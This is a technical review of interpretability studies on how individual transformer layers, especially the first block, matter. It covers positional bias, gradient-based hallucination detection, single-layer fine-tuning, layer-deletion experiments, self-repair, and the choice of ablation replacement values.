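In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used layer conductance to measure how the importance of each word position changes across the layers of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window along each text, one word at a time, and scored each position's contribution to the next-token logit. They kept only words that passed through all ten positions, so that no position would score highly just because certain words tend to occur there.

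They summarised each layer with two fractions: the recency fraction, which is the share of importance at the last two positions, and the primacy fraction, which is the share at the first two. An even spread would give 0.2 for both. The recency fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 in early layers and rose steadily with depth in all four models, until nearly all the importance in the final layer was at the last position. The primacy fraction peaked in early layers, above 0.25 in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, then settled lower. In Phi-2 it was low throughout.

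That rise has to end with all the conductance at the last position, whatever the text. The model computes the next-token logit from that position's vector alone, so after the final block the gradient at every other position is zero. The architecture doesn't determine how the conductance reaches the last position across the earlier layers, and the measurement shows this.

"Recency" is also easy to misread. Because attention mixes words across positions, a high score at the last position in layer 20 can reflect a word from the start of the window. Rahimi and colleagues describe the score as the importance of the slot a token occupies. The same caution applies to their comparison of word types. Function words such as "the" and "of" had higher recency fractions than nouns and verbs through most of the network, while nouns and verbs had higher primacy fractions.

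The profiles barely depended on the text. Profiles for eight texts (stories, encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts) and a copy of one story with its words shuffled had correlations above 0.99. Windows of 50 words gave the same overall pattern. Rahimi and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the profile reflects the model's internal structure, which seems right. It also means the profile has little to do with how the model processes a particular sentence, since shuffling a story's words barely changes the profile. Separating the effects of training and architecture would still require an untrained copy of each model, because shuffling changes only the input.

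These results don't rank the layers, because Rahimi and colleagues scale each layer's scores to add up to 1. Even without scaling, the totals would be the same for every full layer. A plot of these profiles could show that layer 0 spreads its importance more evenly than layer 20, but not that layer 0 has more importance in total.

### Detecting wrong answers from gradients

Gradients at both ends of a network contain enough information to help identify wrong answers. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, built a detector for hallucinations, meaning false answers that a model gives with apparent confidence. It works in four steps:

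1. Follow the question with a fixed reply such as "Sure", and compute the loss on that reply only.
2. Take the gradient of this loss with respect to the second MLP weight matrix in every layer.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between each layer's gradient and reference gradients, which are averages over questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.
4. Give these similarities to a small classifier, which predicts whether the model's answer is right.

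Kamat and colleagues tested the method on eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM3 families. They then repeated the test on the TriviaQA question set using only some of the layers. The last five layers kept 98–99% of the accuracy obtained with all layers, and the first five kept 96–97%. Averaging their figures over the eleven models gives an accuracy of 75.8% with all layers, 74.9% with the last five and 73.7% with the first five. The gap between the last five and the first five ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points across models.

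These percentages of accuracy overstate how well any subset of layers does, because the dataset had equal numbers of right and wrong answers and guessing would score 50%. Counting only the improvement over guessing, the last five layers still kept about 96% of it and the first five about 92%. In all eleven models, the detector did better with the first five layers alone than a detector based on the model's confidence in its answer.

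By the measure Kamat and colleagues use, the final five layers have over 97% of the discriminative gradient signal, and the first five have about 97%. Two separate groups of layers can both come that close to full accuracy only if they contain much the same information, so it is wrong to describe the signal as concentrated in the final five, as Kamat and colleagues do. The better reason for using the final five is speed, because the backward pass can stop early. On Qwen2.5-3B, this cut the time per question from 92 to 68 milliseconds.

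The chain rule explains why such overlap is likely. A layer's weight gradient depends on the layers before and after it. The gradient at layer 0 can therefore reflect what happens in layer 25, and the gradient at layer 25 depends on vectors that layer 0 helped to build. A detector can work well on a layer's gradients even if that layer didn't cause the error.

Two design choices make the method less informative about which layer drives the output. It compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, the quantity most layer profiles plot. It also computes the loss on the word "Sure" rather than on the model's own answer. The method locates where a classifier can find evidence of failure, although Kamat and colleagues present it as offering insight into "where and how model failures originate". The comparison uses groups of at least five layers, so it gives no separate figure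 for layer 0.

### The best single layer to tune

The most striking result for a single layer comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant-Layer ZO*, studied zeroth-order fine-tuning, a method that needs no backward pass. It nudges the weights $\theta$ in a random direction $z$, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

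$$\hat g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon z)-\mathcal{L}(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z$$

It then moves the weights a small step against $\hat g$ and repeats the process thousands of times.

This is closely related to gradient saliency. For a small $\epsilon$, the fraction is approximately the dot product of $z$ with the true gradient. If the entries of $z$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average square of that dot product is the squared length of the gradient. A layer's typical response to small random changes to its weights therefore estimates its weight-gradient norm using only forward passes.

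Yu and colleagues tuned each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers separately while freezing the others. One of their tasks was the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), in which the model answers yes or no to whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. Accuracy was 36.54% before tuning. Tuning only layer 1, the second block, raised it to 64.42%, the best result for any single layer and slightly above the 63.46% from tuning the whole model. Tuning only layer 0, the first block, gave 37.5%, one of the worst single-layer results.

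The WSC scores move in steps of about 0.96 points, as they would on a test of 104 questions, which would make layer 0's gain a single question. A bigger concern is that 36.54 and 63.46 add up to exactly 100. A model would get those two scores if it answered "yes" to every question before tuning and "no" to every question afterwards. Accuracy alone can't show whether this happened, but if it did, much of layer 1's apparent advantage on WSC would come from a change in the model's default answer rather than better handling of pronouns.

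Layer 1 also scored highest on the other two tasks in the full sweep, but by smaller margins. On COPA, which tests commonsense reasoning about causes and effects, layer 1 scored 87 and layer 0 scored 82, against 81 without tuning. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, layer 1 scored 41.05 and layer 0 scored 36.95, against 19.73 without tuning. Layer 0 was the second-best layer on DROP, with about four fifths of layer 1's gain. Quoting only the WSC result therefore makes layer 0 seem much less useful to tune than it is.

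In Qwen3-8B, layer 6 was the best layer to tune. It came first on COPA and DROP and tied with six other layers on WSC. Tuning layer 0 left the COPA score unchanged and slightly lowered the DROP and WSC scores.

Layers 1 and 6 are each the first in their model to produce extreme activations. Yu and colleagues pick the layer before training by finding the earliest one whose largest output activation is more than 1,000 times the average. In LLaMA2-7B, tuning only the 1% of layer 1's MLP channels with the most extreme activations gave 62.5% on WSC, while tuning only the rest of that MLP gave 37.5%.

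Yu and colleagues attribute the layer's dominance to the loss being very sensitive to small changes there, and to those changes entering the residual stream early enough to affect many later layers. Neither property is sufficient by itself. Layer 0 is even earlier but isn't the dominant layer. Small changes to layer 30 of LLaMA2-7B also affected the loss noticeably, but tuning only that layer didn't improve the COPA score and added less than 2 points on DROP.

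#### Why the best layer to tune may not drive the output

How well tuning a layer works depends on whether better weights exist for it and whether the training method can find them, while the layer's influence on an output depends on its current weights. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is positive, and layer 0 contributes 2.9 to the score while layer 1 contributes 0.1. Layer 0 drives the answer, and removing layer 1 would not change it. But training could change layer 1's contribution to −4, which would bring the total to −1.1 and flip the answer to "no". Layer 1 would then be a good layer to tune, even though it had almost no influence before.

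Conversely, tuning a layer that every prediction depends on can achieve little if the layer already works about as well as it can, or if it is so delicate that random changes mostly do damage.

Yu and colleagues' results depend heavily on the training method. When they tuned single layers of LLaMA2-7B with ordinary gradients, layer 0 alone reached 64.42% on WSC, the same score layer 1 had reached with zeroth-order search, which uses only forward passes. Useful changes to layer 0 therefore existed, but the zeroth-order search had not found them.

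### Comparing the profiles

Yu and colleagues also tuned all of LLaMA2-7B with the zeroth-order method, then restored the original weights everywhere except one layer. This gives a third way to choose a top layer in the same model on the same tasks. The table lists the top layer under each method, with its score.

| LLaMA2-7B | WSC | COPA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer tuned alone, zeroth-order | 1 (64.42) | 1 (87) | 1 (41.05) |
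| Best layer tuned alone, ordinary gradients | 8 (71.15) | 20 (90) | 6 (47.48) |
| Best layer to keep after tuning the whole model | 7 (39.42) | 1 (86) | 1 (31.15) |
| Layer 0 tuned alone, zeroth-order | 37.5 | 82 | 36.95 |
| Layer 0 tuned alone, ordinary gradients | 64.42 | 87 | 45.31 |
| No tuning | 36.54 | 81 | 19.73 |

Five layers rank first at least once, but layer 0 never does. Some of these leads are narrow. With ordinary gradients, COPA scores ranged only from 80 to 90 across all 32 layers, and Yu and colleagues used a single random seed unless they stated otherwise, so layer 20 may have ranked first there by chance. Scores on DROP fall much more regularly from early to late layers. With ordinary gradients, layers 0 to 12 all scored between 43 and 48, and layers 18 to 31 all scored below 38. It is reasonable to say that early layers are better to tune for DROP, but layer 0 does not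 stand out among them.

Hou and Castanon's best saliency maps came from the middle of RoBERTa, and Kamat and colleagues' detector did slightly better with the last layers than with the first. The results across these studies are compatible, because a layer can give a poor map of the important words and still be a good place to intervene. But it is unsafe to assume that the most important layer in one study will also be the most important in another.

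The most relevant comparison for layer 0 is between two measures of sensitivity to weight changes. Abbes and colleagues found that weight gradients were nearly flat across layers, whereas Yu and colleagues found that random nudges to the weights of LLaMA2-7B barely changed the loss at most layers but changed it strongly at layer 1. For small enough nudges, the two methods should give similar profiles on the same model. The difference could come from the models, since LLaMA2-7B's extreme activations begin at layer 1, or from the size of the nudges, which may be large enough for the curvature of the loss to matter. Running both measures on one model would help distinguish these explanations.

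## What happens when the first layer is removed

Layer 0 usually stands out in deletion experiments but rarely in tuning experiments. When researchers make the residual stream skip the first block of a trained language model, the model generally stops producing usable predictions. When they skip a middle block instead, the model often does almost as well as before.

Most of these studies measure the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

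### Skipping one block at a time

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) replaced the 32 blocks of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time, with the identity function. Only the first block was crucial. Skipping any other block barely raised perplexity.

They knew of no earlier attempt on transformers but pointed to a precedent in image classifiers. Veit and colleagues showed in 2016 that residual networks tolerate the deletion of single layers, whereas networks without skip connections do not. The first layer was the exception there too, which suggests that the cause isn't specific to language.

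Belrose and colleagues also compared what each block adds to the residual stream with the gradient of the loss at that depth. In every block, the cosine similarity between the two was negative at least 95% of the time, so the blocks' outputs nearly always lower the loss to first order. The similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but those between random vectors of the same dimension rarely exceeded 0.0006. By this test, all 32 blocks help the prediction, although only one appears to in the deletion test.

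Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, repeated the deletions on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also swapped neighbouring blocks, for example running block 5 before block 4. The models typically kept 72–95% of their top predictions, and most of the damage came from changes at the two ends of the network. In the middle, swapping two blocks did less harm than deleting one.

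Dropping layer 0 or swapping it with layer 1 was catastrophic in all eight models. The swap is more informative because it keeps every weight in the model. Layer 0 still runs, but only after layer 1 has processed the raw embeddings. The model therefore needs layer 0 to run first, and including its output in the final sum isn't enough. After either intervention, the models spread their probability over many tokens instead of repeating a single one, as one would expect if they could no longer use information from the input.

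In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) describe the loss of either the first block (layer 0) or the second (layer 1) as catastrophic in LLaMA-2-7B, a more recent model, but they give no perplexity for either. They tested 31 of the model's 32 blocks, and removing any one of 21 raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points from the intact model's 5.47. This model's extreme activations begin in layer 1, so skipping that layer presumably removes them.

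Basu and colleagues also measured how each block responds to small errors, which poorly predicted the effect of removing the block. They added a slight error to the embeddings and tracked the ratio of its squared size to the squared length of the stream. Layer 0 amplified this ratio by a factor of 9.41 in LLaMA-2-7B and reduced it to about a quarter in GPT-2 Small, yet deleting layer 0 ruins both models. Layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B multiplied the ratio by 1.13, close to the 1.043 of layer 12, the block whose removal did the least damage.

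Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, removed only part of a block. In his 12-block, 125-million-parameter model, a quarter of each MLP consists of units that compute explicit logical combinations such as "A and not B". Zeroing the output of these units in layer 0 raised perplexity by about 187 points, roughly a ninefold increase. Doing the same in each deeper layer raised perplexity by between 1 and 6 points.

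These results don't establish that the model depends on the logic in layer 0, the only layer where the units clearly combine two inputs. The damage from removing those units grew slightly during training, from 2.08 to 2.23 nats, while the two-input logic in layer 0 steadily weakened. Oskin also ran a control that zeroed the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units. Across all 12 layers together, the damage was 4.63 nats, against 5.16 for the logical units. He reports no such control for layer 0 alone, so the 187 points may simply result from losing a quarter of layer 0's MLP, whatever those units compute.

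### A model in which layer 0 scores zero

The clearest contrary result comes from SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 blocks. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) reports how much perplexity rises when each block is ablated. The increase is 0.0% for layer 0, 2,737% for layer 1 and 63,419% for layer 11. The layers are numbered from 0 to 29, so layer 0 must be the first of the 30 blocks, not the embedding.

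The explanation is more likely in the ablation itself, which replaced a layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow \frac{W_{\ell-1} + W_{\ell+1}}{2}$$

This formula is undefined at layer 0, which has no layer before it, and at layer 29, which has none after it. Those are the only two layers listed at exactly 0.0%. Wietrzykowski doesn't explain how he handled them, but most likely the code left their weights unchanged. The perplexity would then have stayed at its starting value of 22.60, a rise of exactly zero, and the table would contain no measurement of layer 0.

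A second test in the same paper does include the first and last layers. Wietrzykowski tested 13 of the 30 layers, adding random noise to one layer's weights at a time. The noise had half the standard deviation of the weights. The table shows the percentage changes in perplexity, calculated from his results.

| Layer | Change after averaging neighbours | Change after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% (undefined) | +71% |
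| 1 | +2,737% | +142% |
| 8 | +2,396% | +158% |
| 10 | +9,871% | +160% |
| 11 | +63,419% | +19,030% |
| 17 | −0.6% | −18% |
| 29 | 0.0% (undefined) | +5,604% |

Noise in layer 29 raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289, so its 0.0% can't mean the model doesn't need it. Noise in layer 0 raised perplexity to 38.6, the sixth-largest rise among the 13 layers. This is evidence against layer 0 being the most fragile layer in this model, and layer 11 scores far higher on both tests. But adding noise of this size is very different from removing the layer. The noisy weights still have a correlation of about 0.89 with the originals, so most of what layer 0 does could survive.

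Averaging isn't removal either. It puts a different block in the layer's place, and that block still writes to the stream. Another measurement in the paper suggests how different it is. Wietrzykowski took the change in weights from each layer to the next and found that consecutive changes had a correlation of about −0.5 in every component. He interprets this as an oscillation across depth. Completely unrelated layers would give the same number. If the weights of three successive layers are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then

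$$\mathrm{corr}(W_{\ell+1}-W_\ell,\; W_{\ell+2}-W_{\ell+1}) = \frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\tfrac12$$

because the middle layer appears in both differences with opposite signs. If neighbouring layers really are unrelated, their average is no better an approximation of the missing layer than random weights would be. The scores for layers 1 to 28 then measure how much harm a block of wrong weights does at each depth.

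Another experiment bears indirectly on layer 0. The table labels nine layers as redundant, including layers 0 and 29. Setting the weights of all nine to zero, which amounts to skipping them, raised perplexity to 15.5 million. Zeroing just two of them raised it to 969,198, but Wietrzykowski doesn't name the two. All of these figures come from ten sentences. A direct test would skip layer 0 alone and measure perplexity on much more text. Until someone does that, it's unclear whether SmolLM2-135M is a counterexample.

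### Why so much depends on the first block

Removing layer 0 disturbs every later block, which accounts for some of the damage. But position alone can't explain why skipping layer 0 in Pythia 6.9B is ruinous while skipping layer 1 makes almost no difference, since 31 blocks follow layer 0 and 30 follow layer 1. Layer 0 must also do something that the later blocks do not.

Lad and colleagues propose that the first layer is "an extension of the embedding". In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run side by side on the same input, so the first MLP receives only the token's own embedding. Its output for each token in the vocabulary is therefore fixed in advance, and one could add it to the token's embedding to make a second, richer embedding table:

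$$E'[t] = E[t] + \mathrm{MLP}_0\big(\mathrm{norm}(E[t])\big)$$

Here $E[t]$ is the embedding of token $t$. On this view, the first MLP learns to do part of the work of representing a token, and blocks 1 onwards learn to work with $E'$. Skipping layer 0 gives them $E$ instead, a kind of vector they never had to process during training.

Lad and colleagues go further and write that the first layer depends only on the current token. That can't be right for the whole layer, because it contains attention. In GPT-2 it isn't strictly right even for the MLP, which runs after attention and so receives some context. The claim is better put as a matter of degree, which an experimenter could test by replacing the first MLP's output at each position with its average output for that token across many texts. A very small rise in loss would mean that the MLP acts as a lookup table, and a large rise would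 mean that context matters.

The growth of the residual stream supports the idea that later blocks depend on layer 0's output more than on the embedding. Basu and colleagues found that the stream in GPT-2 Small becomes about 11 times longer as it passes through layer 0. The vector that layer 0 adds must therefore be at least ten times as long as the embedding, and the sum points within about 5 degrees of that vector. Nearly everything block 1 receives in this model thus comes from layer 0. If layer 0 is removed, block 1 receives only the embedding, which it scales up to full size when it normalises its input.

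The MLP is the most fragile part of layer 0 in GPT-2 Small. When Basu and colleagues heavily compressed only the MLP's first weight matrix, one of 468 matrices in the model, perplexity rose from 23 to about 460,000. Compressing the value matrices in layer 0's attention did very little harm. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257, so the compressed model was confidently wrong rather than uncertain. The models with a missing first block were uncertain, which suggests that corrupting the first layer causes a different kind of failure from removing it.

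Those huge numbers are also due in large part to a crude compression method. A better method chooses which weights to drop based on typical activations as well as the size of the weights. Dropping half the weights throughout the model this way raised perplexity from 15.7 to 34.6 on the same text. Leaving layer 0's first MLP matrix uncompressed only reduced it to 32.3. Larger models can also be more robust. In Mistral-7B, dropping 90% of the weights in any one layer raised perplexity by at most 33 points. The first MLP in such a model may still be an extended embedding, but with enough spare capacity to tolerate damage that would severely degrade GPT-2.

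#### Four stages of inference

For Lad and colleagues, the extended embedding is only the beginning. They suggest that language models work in four overlapping stages:

1. Detokenisation: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the layers up to about the middle build features such as which meaning of a word applies.
3. Prediction ensembling: later layers turn these features into candidates for the next token.
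4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress unlikely candidates.

The first stage, in which the model has to reassemble words that the tokeniser split into several pieces, has some direct support. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 attends from the last piece of a word such as "refurbishments" mainly to its first piece, and doesn't do so for random strings of tokens. Across the models, attention in the early layers is also strongly biased towards nearby tokens.

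For the second stage, simple classifiers were trained to decide whether "bank" means the same thing in two sentences. Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers, even though predictions decoded from those layers were still very uncertain. Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint and are densest at around 85% of the model's depth. Neurons that suppress tokens take over near the end.

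The scheme from Lad and colleagues is a reasonable summary of broad trends, and they are clear that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. Under this scheme, layer 0 has an important role but doesn't hold any particular answer. If it is removed, the model can't begin detokenisation, so all later processing suffers.

### General collapse and specific losses

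Unlike a general collapse, a loss confined mainly to one behaviour is evidence about where the model computes it.

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested the models on maths problems and trivia questions. Maths accuracy fell by 60–80% without layer 23 in Qwen, or without layer 15 or 18 in Llama, while the largest drops on trivia were only 10–30%. Qwen remained largely fluent without layer 23. The same layers stayed critical in versions of each model that had gone through instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning.

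Removing "Layer 1" from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text. Nepal and colleagues don't make clear whether they number the deleted layers from zero, as they do elsewhere in the paper. If they do, Qwen's "Layer 1" is its second block. They also conclude that factual recall has no critical layers, but this can hold only if the earliest layers are excluded, because a model that can't write coherently can't answer trivia questions.

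The case for layer 23 is therefore much stronger than a deletion result for layer 0 could be, but some of the difference between maths and trivia could come from the length of the answers. A maths solution has many steps, while a trivia answer may be two words. A damaged model that gets each token right 99% of the time has a 98% chance of getting two tokens in a row right, but only a 37% chance with 100. Comparing maths with another task that needs long answers would help to rule out answer length as a cause.

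Answer format changes which layers seem important, even when the questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When they scored the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out their answers, deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. On written maths problems, deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last) badly hurt Qwen3-8B, with accuracy falling by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

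The deletion results for Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 are based mainly on probabilities and perplexity. They are good evidence that those models need their first block, but weaker evidence that the models can do without the others, partly because of what Song and colleagues found about written answers and partly because later layers can compensate for a missing one (self-repair).

Song and colleagues' deletions also can't support their conclusion that LLaMA-3.1-8B's ability to retrieve information lies mainly in its early layers. When the model had to find the value stored with a given key, deleting one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while deleting later layers barely changed it. But deleting early layers also lowered accuracy by up to 30 points on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible ending for a passage. A model that can't process its input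 properly will do badly at both. The larger drop in retrieval doesn't show that early layers specialise in it either, because the intact model was nearly perfect at retrieval and had more accuracy to lose. On a four-option test, a model that starts at 60% can lose only 35 points before it is guessing.

An experimenter has to remove less than the whole layer to find something specific in layer 0. Oskin projected single directions out of layer 0's output in his 125-million-parameter model, and compared the damage with that from removing a random direction of the same size. One direction separates function words such as "the" from content words. Removing it raised the loss 148 times as much as removing the random direction, and the damage was 1.6 times as great at function words as elsewhere. For a second direction, which marks sentence boundaries, the ratios were 228 and 4.2. The second result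 is better evidence of a specific role, because the damage was concentrated where one would expect it if the model uses that direction to track sentence boundaries. The first direction, with a ratio of 1.6, seems to matter almost as much at other words as at function words.

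## When ablation hides a component's importance

The small losses from skipping middle blocks may be partly due to self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. A block can therefore contribute a lot to a model's predictions and still seem dispensable. Ablation can also overstate a component's importance when the replacement value itself disrupts the model's predictions.

### The Hydra effect

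McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and had the model supply the final fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. On each prompt they tracked the logit of the model's top token relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. They scored the attention and MLP parts of every layer separately.

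The direct effect is what a part adds to that logit by itself. The final residual stream is a sum of contributions, so the logits are too, provided the final normalisation factor $\sigma$ stays at its value from the intact run. For attention output $a_\ell$ and top token $i$, leaving out the subtraction of the average,

$$\mathrm{DE}_\ell = \left[\frac{a_\ell}{\sigma}\,G\,W_U\right]_i$$

where $G$ is the learned gain and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The total effect is the change in the same logit under resample ablation, with the rest of the model free to respond. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts, because single replacements gave noisy results.

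For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and should also leave later layers with worse inputs. The two measures correlated poorly everywhere except in the late layers.

To find out why, they removed one layer and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, a single later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the removal.

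Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball":

| Contribution to the logit | Intact | Attention layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| The attention layer | +2.0 | 0 |
| A later attention layer | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| A later MLP | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 6.9 |

The direct effect is 2.0, but ablation shows a fall of only 0.6, because the later layers restore 1.4.

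Ablation hides the layer's importance in only half of that 1.4. In the intact model, the MLP subtracts 0.7 because the attention layer adds 2.0, so it's fair to count that subtraction against the attention layer. The later attention layer adds the other 0.7 only after the earlier one is removed, which hides part of what the earlier layer normally contributes.

Removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. When a middle layer was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The later layers' response tracked the size of the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. At every layer past 13, the compensation was incomplete on average. The last layers' effect was almost entirely direct, since few layers follow them.

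Kevin Wang and colleagues described backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small in 2022 and suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would reward redundancy. But Chinchilla also shows backup behaviour and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

### How far self-repair goes and what causes it

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models and tested the models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

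Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no single percentage describes it. On some tokens the later layers overcorrected, and the prediction improved without the head.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually makes the final residual vector shorter, and dividing by a smaller number scales up everything that is left. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after,

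$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Take a logit of 15, a head that adds 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the loss has disappeared without any later layer doing anything differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, and they treat the figure as a rough indication. (Elsewhere they give it as a share of the self-repair, which is not the same quantity.)

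Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in late MLPs that counteract a head's contribution, and do so less when the head is ablated. A few of these neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair. For one late head in Llama-7B, the strongest neuron restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. The neurons differed between prompts, and they doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism.

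Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$ and fitted a straight line:

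$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, meaning that they oppose the signal more strongly as it gets stronger. A backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line with a sudden rise, and the tests at intermediate strengths didn't show that. On this account, deletion removes opposition that was already present.

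Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in these tests. This doesn't refute the estimate of 30%, because the tests swapped a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector the way deleting a head does. Most of the evidence for a single mechanism also comes from one task with a one-word answer.

If later components respond in proportion to a change in a component's output, a gradient computed in the intact model already includes their response, because the backward pass runs through them. Gradient times activation would then give the component a low score for the same reason that ablation does, so agreement between the two methods would not confirm that the component has little direct effect.

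A backup that is completely inactive would be even harder to detect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone can all be identical to those of an irrelevant component. They tested real backups in GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". Removing all three lowered the logit margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so their response had made up for part of the loss.

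The best score computed from the intact model alone was gradient-based, and it ranked a backup head above another head 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94.1%. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they weren't fully dormant. Ahmad and colleagues also report that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit follow their straight-line rule, all as counterweights, so the two accounts are closer than the words "dormant" and "standing" suggest.

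### The replacement value

Changing the replacement value can reverse an ablation result. In a 2026 test on Gemma-2-2B, an experimenter looked for the attention head behind a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to repeated words. (A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many separate patterns.) Zero-ablating one head in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. These effect sizes come from one run in a single forum study of one layer in one model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

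The disagreement makes sense because zeroing removes the head's average output, while mean ablation keeps it. From these figures, the feature seems to need that average, but not anything the head computes from a particular prompt. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses mean ablation because later layers are calibrated to the average, so zeroing it inflates a head's apparent importance.

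Zero often isn't a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so the neutral point is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on a true statement puts it on the "false" side of neutral, four times as far away as a false statement would. If later layers keep responding in proportion, they receive a strong signal for "false" instead of no signal.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a remedy. They separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or give later layers unfamiliar activations. Their method replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

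$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, $D$ is the set of inputs for the task, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two outputs. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest expected loss, so no other replacement chosen without regard to the input can do better. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant. Resample ablation draws a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average over constants and can't be lower than the loss from the best one. All these methods delete the same information, so any loss beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

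Li and Janson found that the excess was large in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. So for a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing did not come from missing information.

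Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of self-repair. It replaces a component's output with the constant that lets the rest of the model perform best, and any backups improve that performance. A component with a perfect backup would therefore score close to zero. The method is better for measuring how well the model could perform without a component than for showing what the component does in normal operation.

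### Comparing early and late layers

An early component has more layers after it that can compensate for its loss, and also more that its loss can disrupt. The measured damage is roughly

$$\text{damage} = \text{deletion} + \text{disruption} - \text{repair}$$

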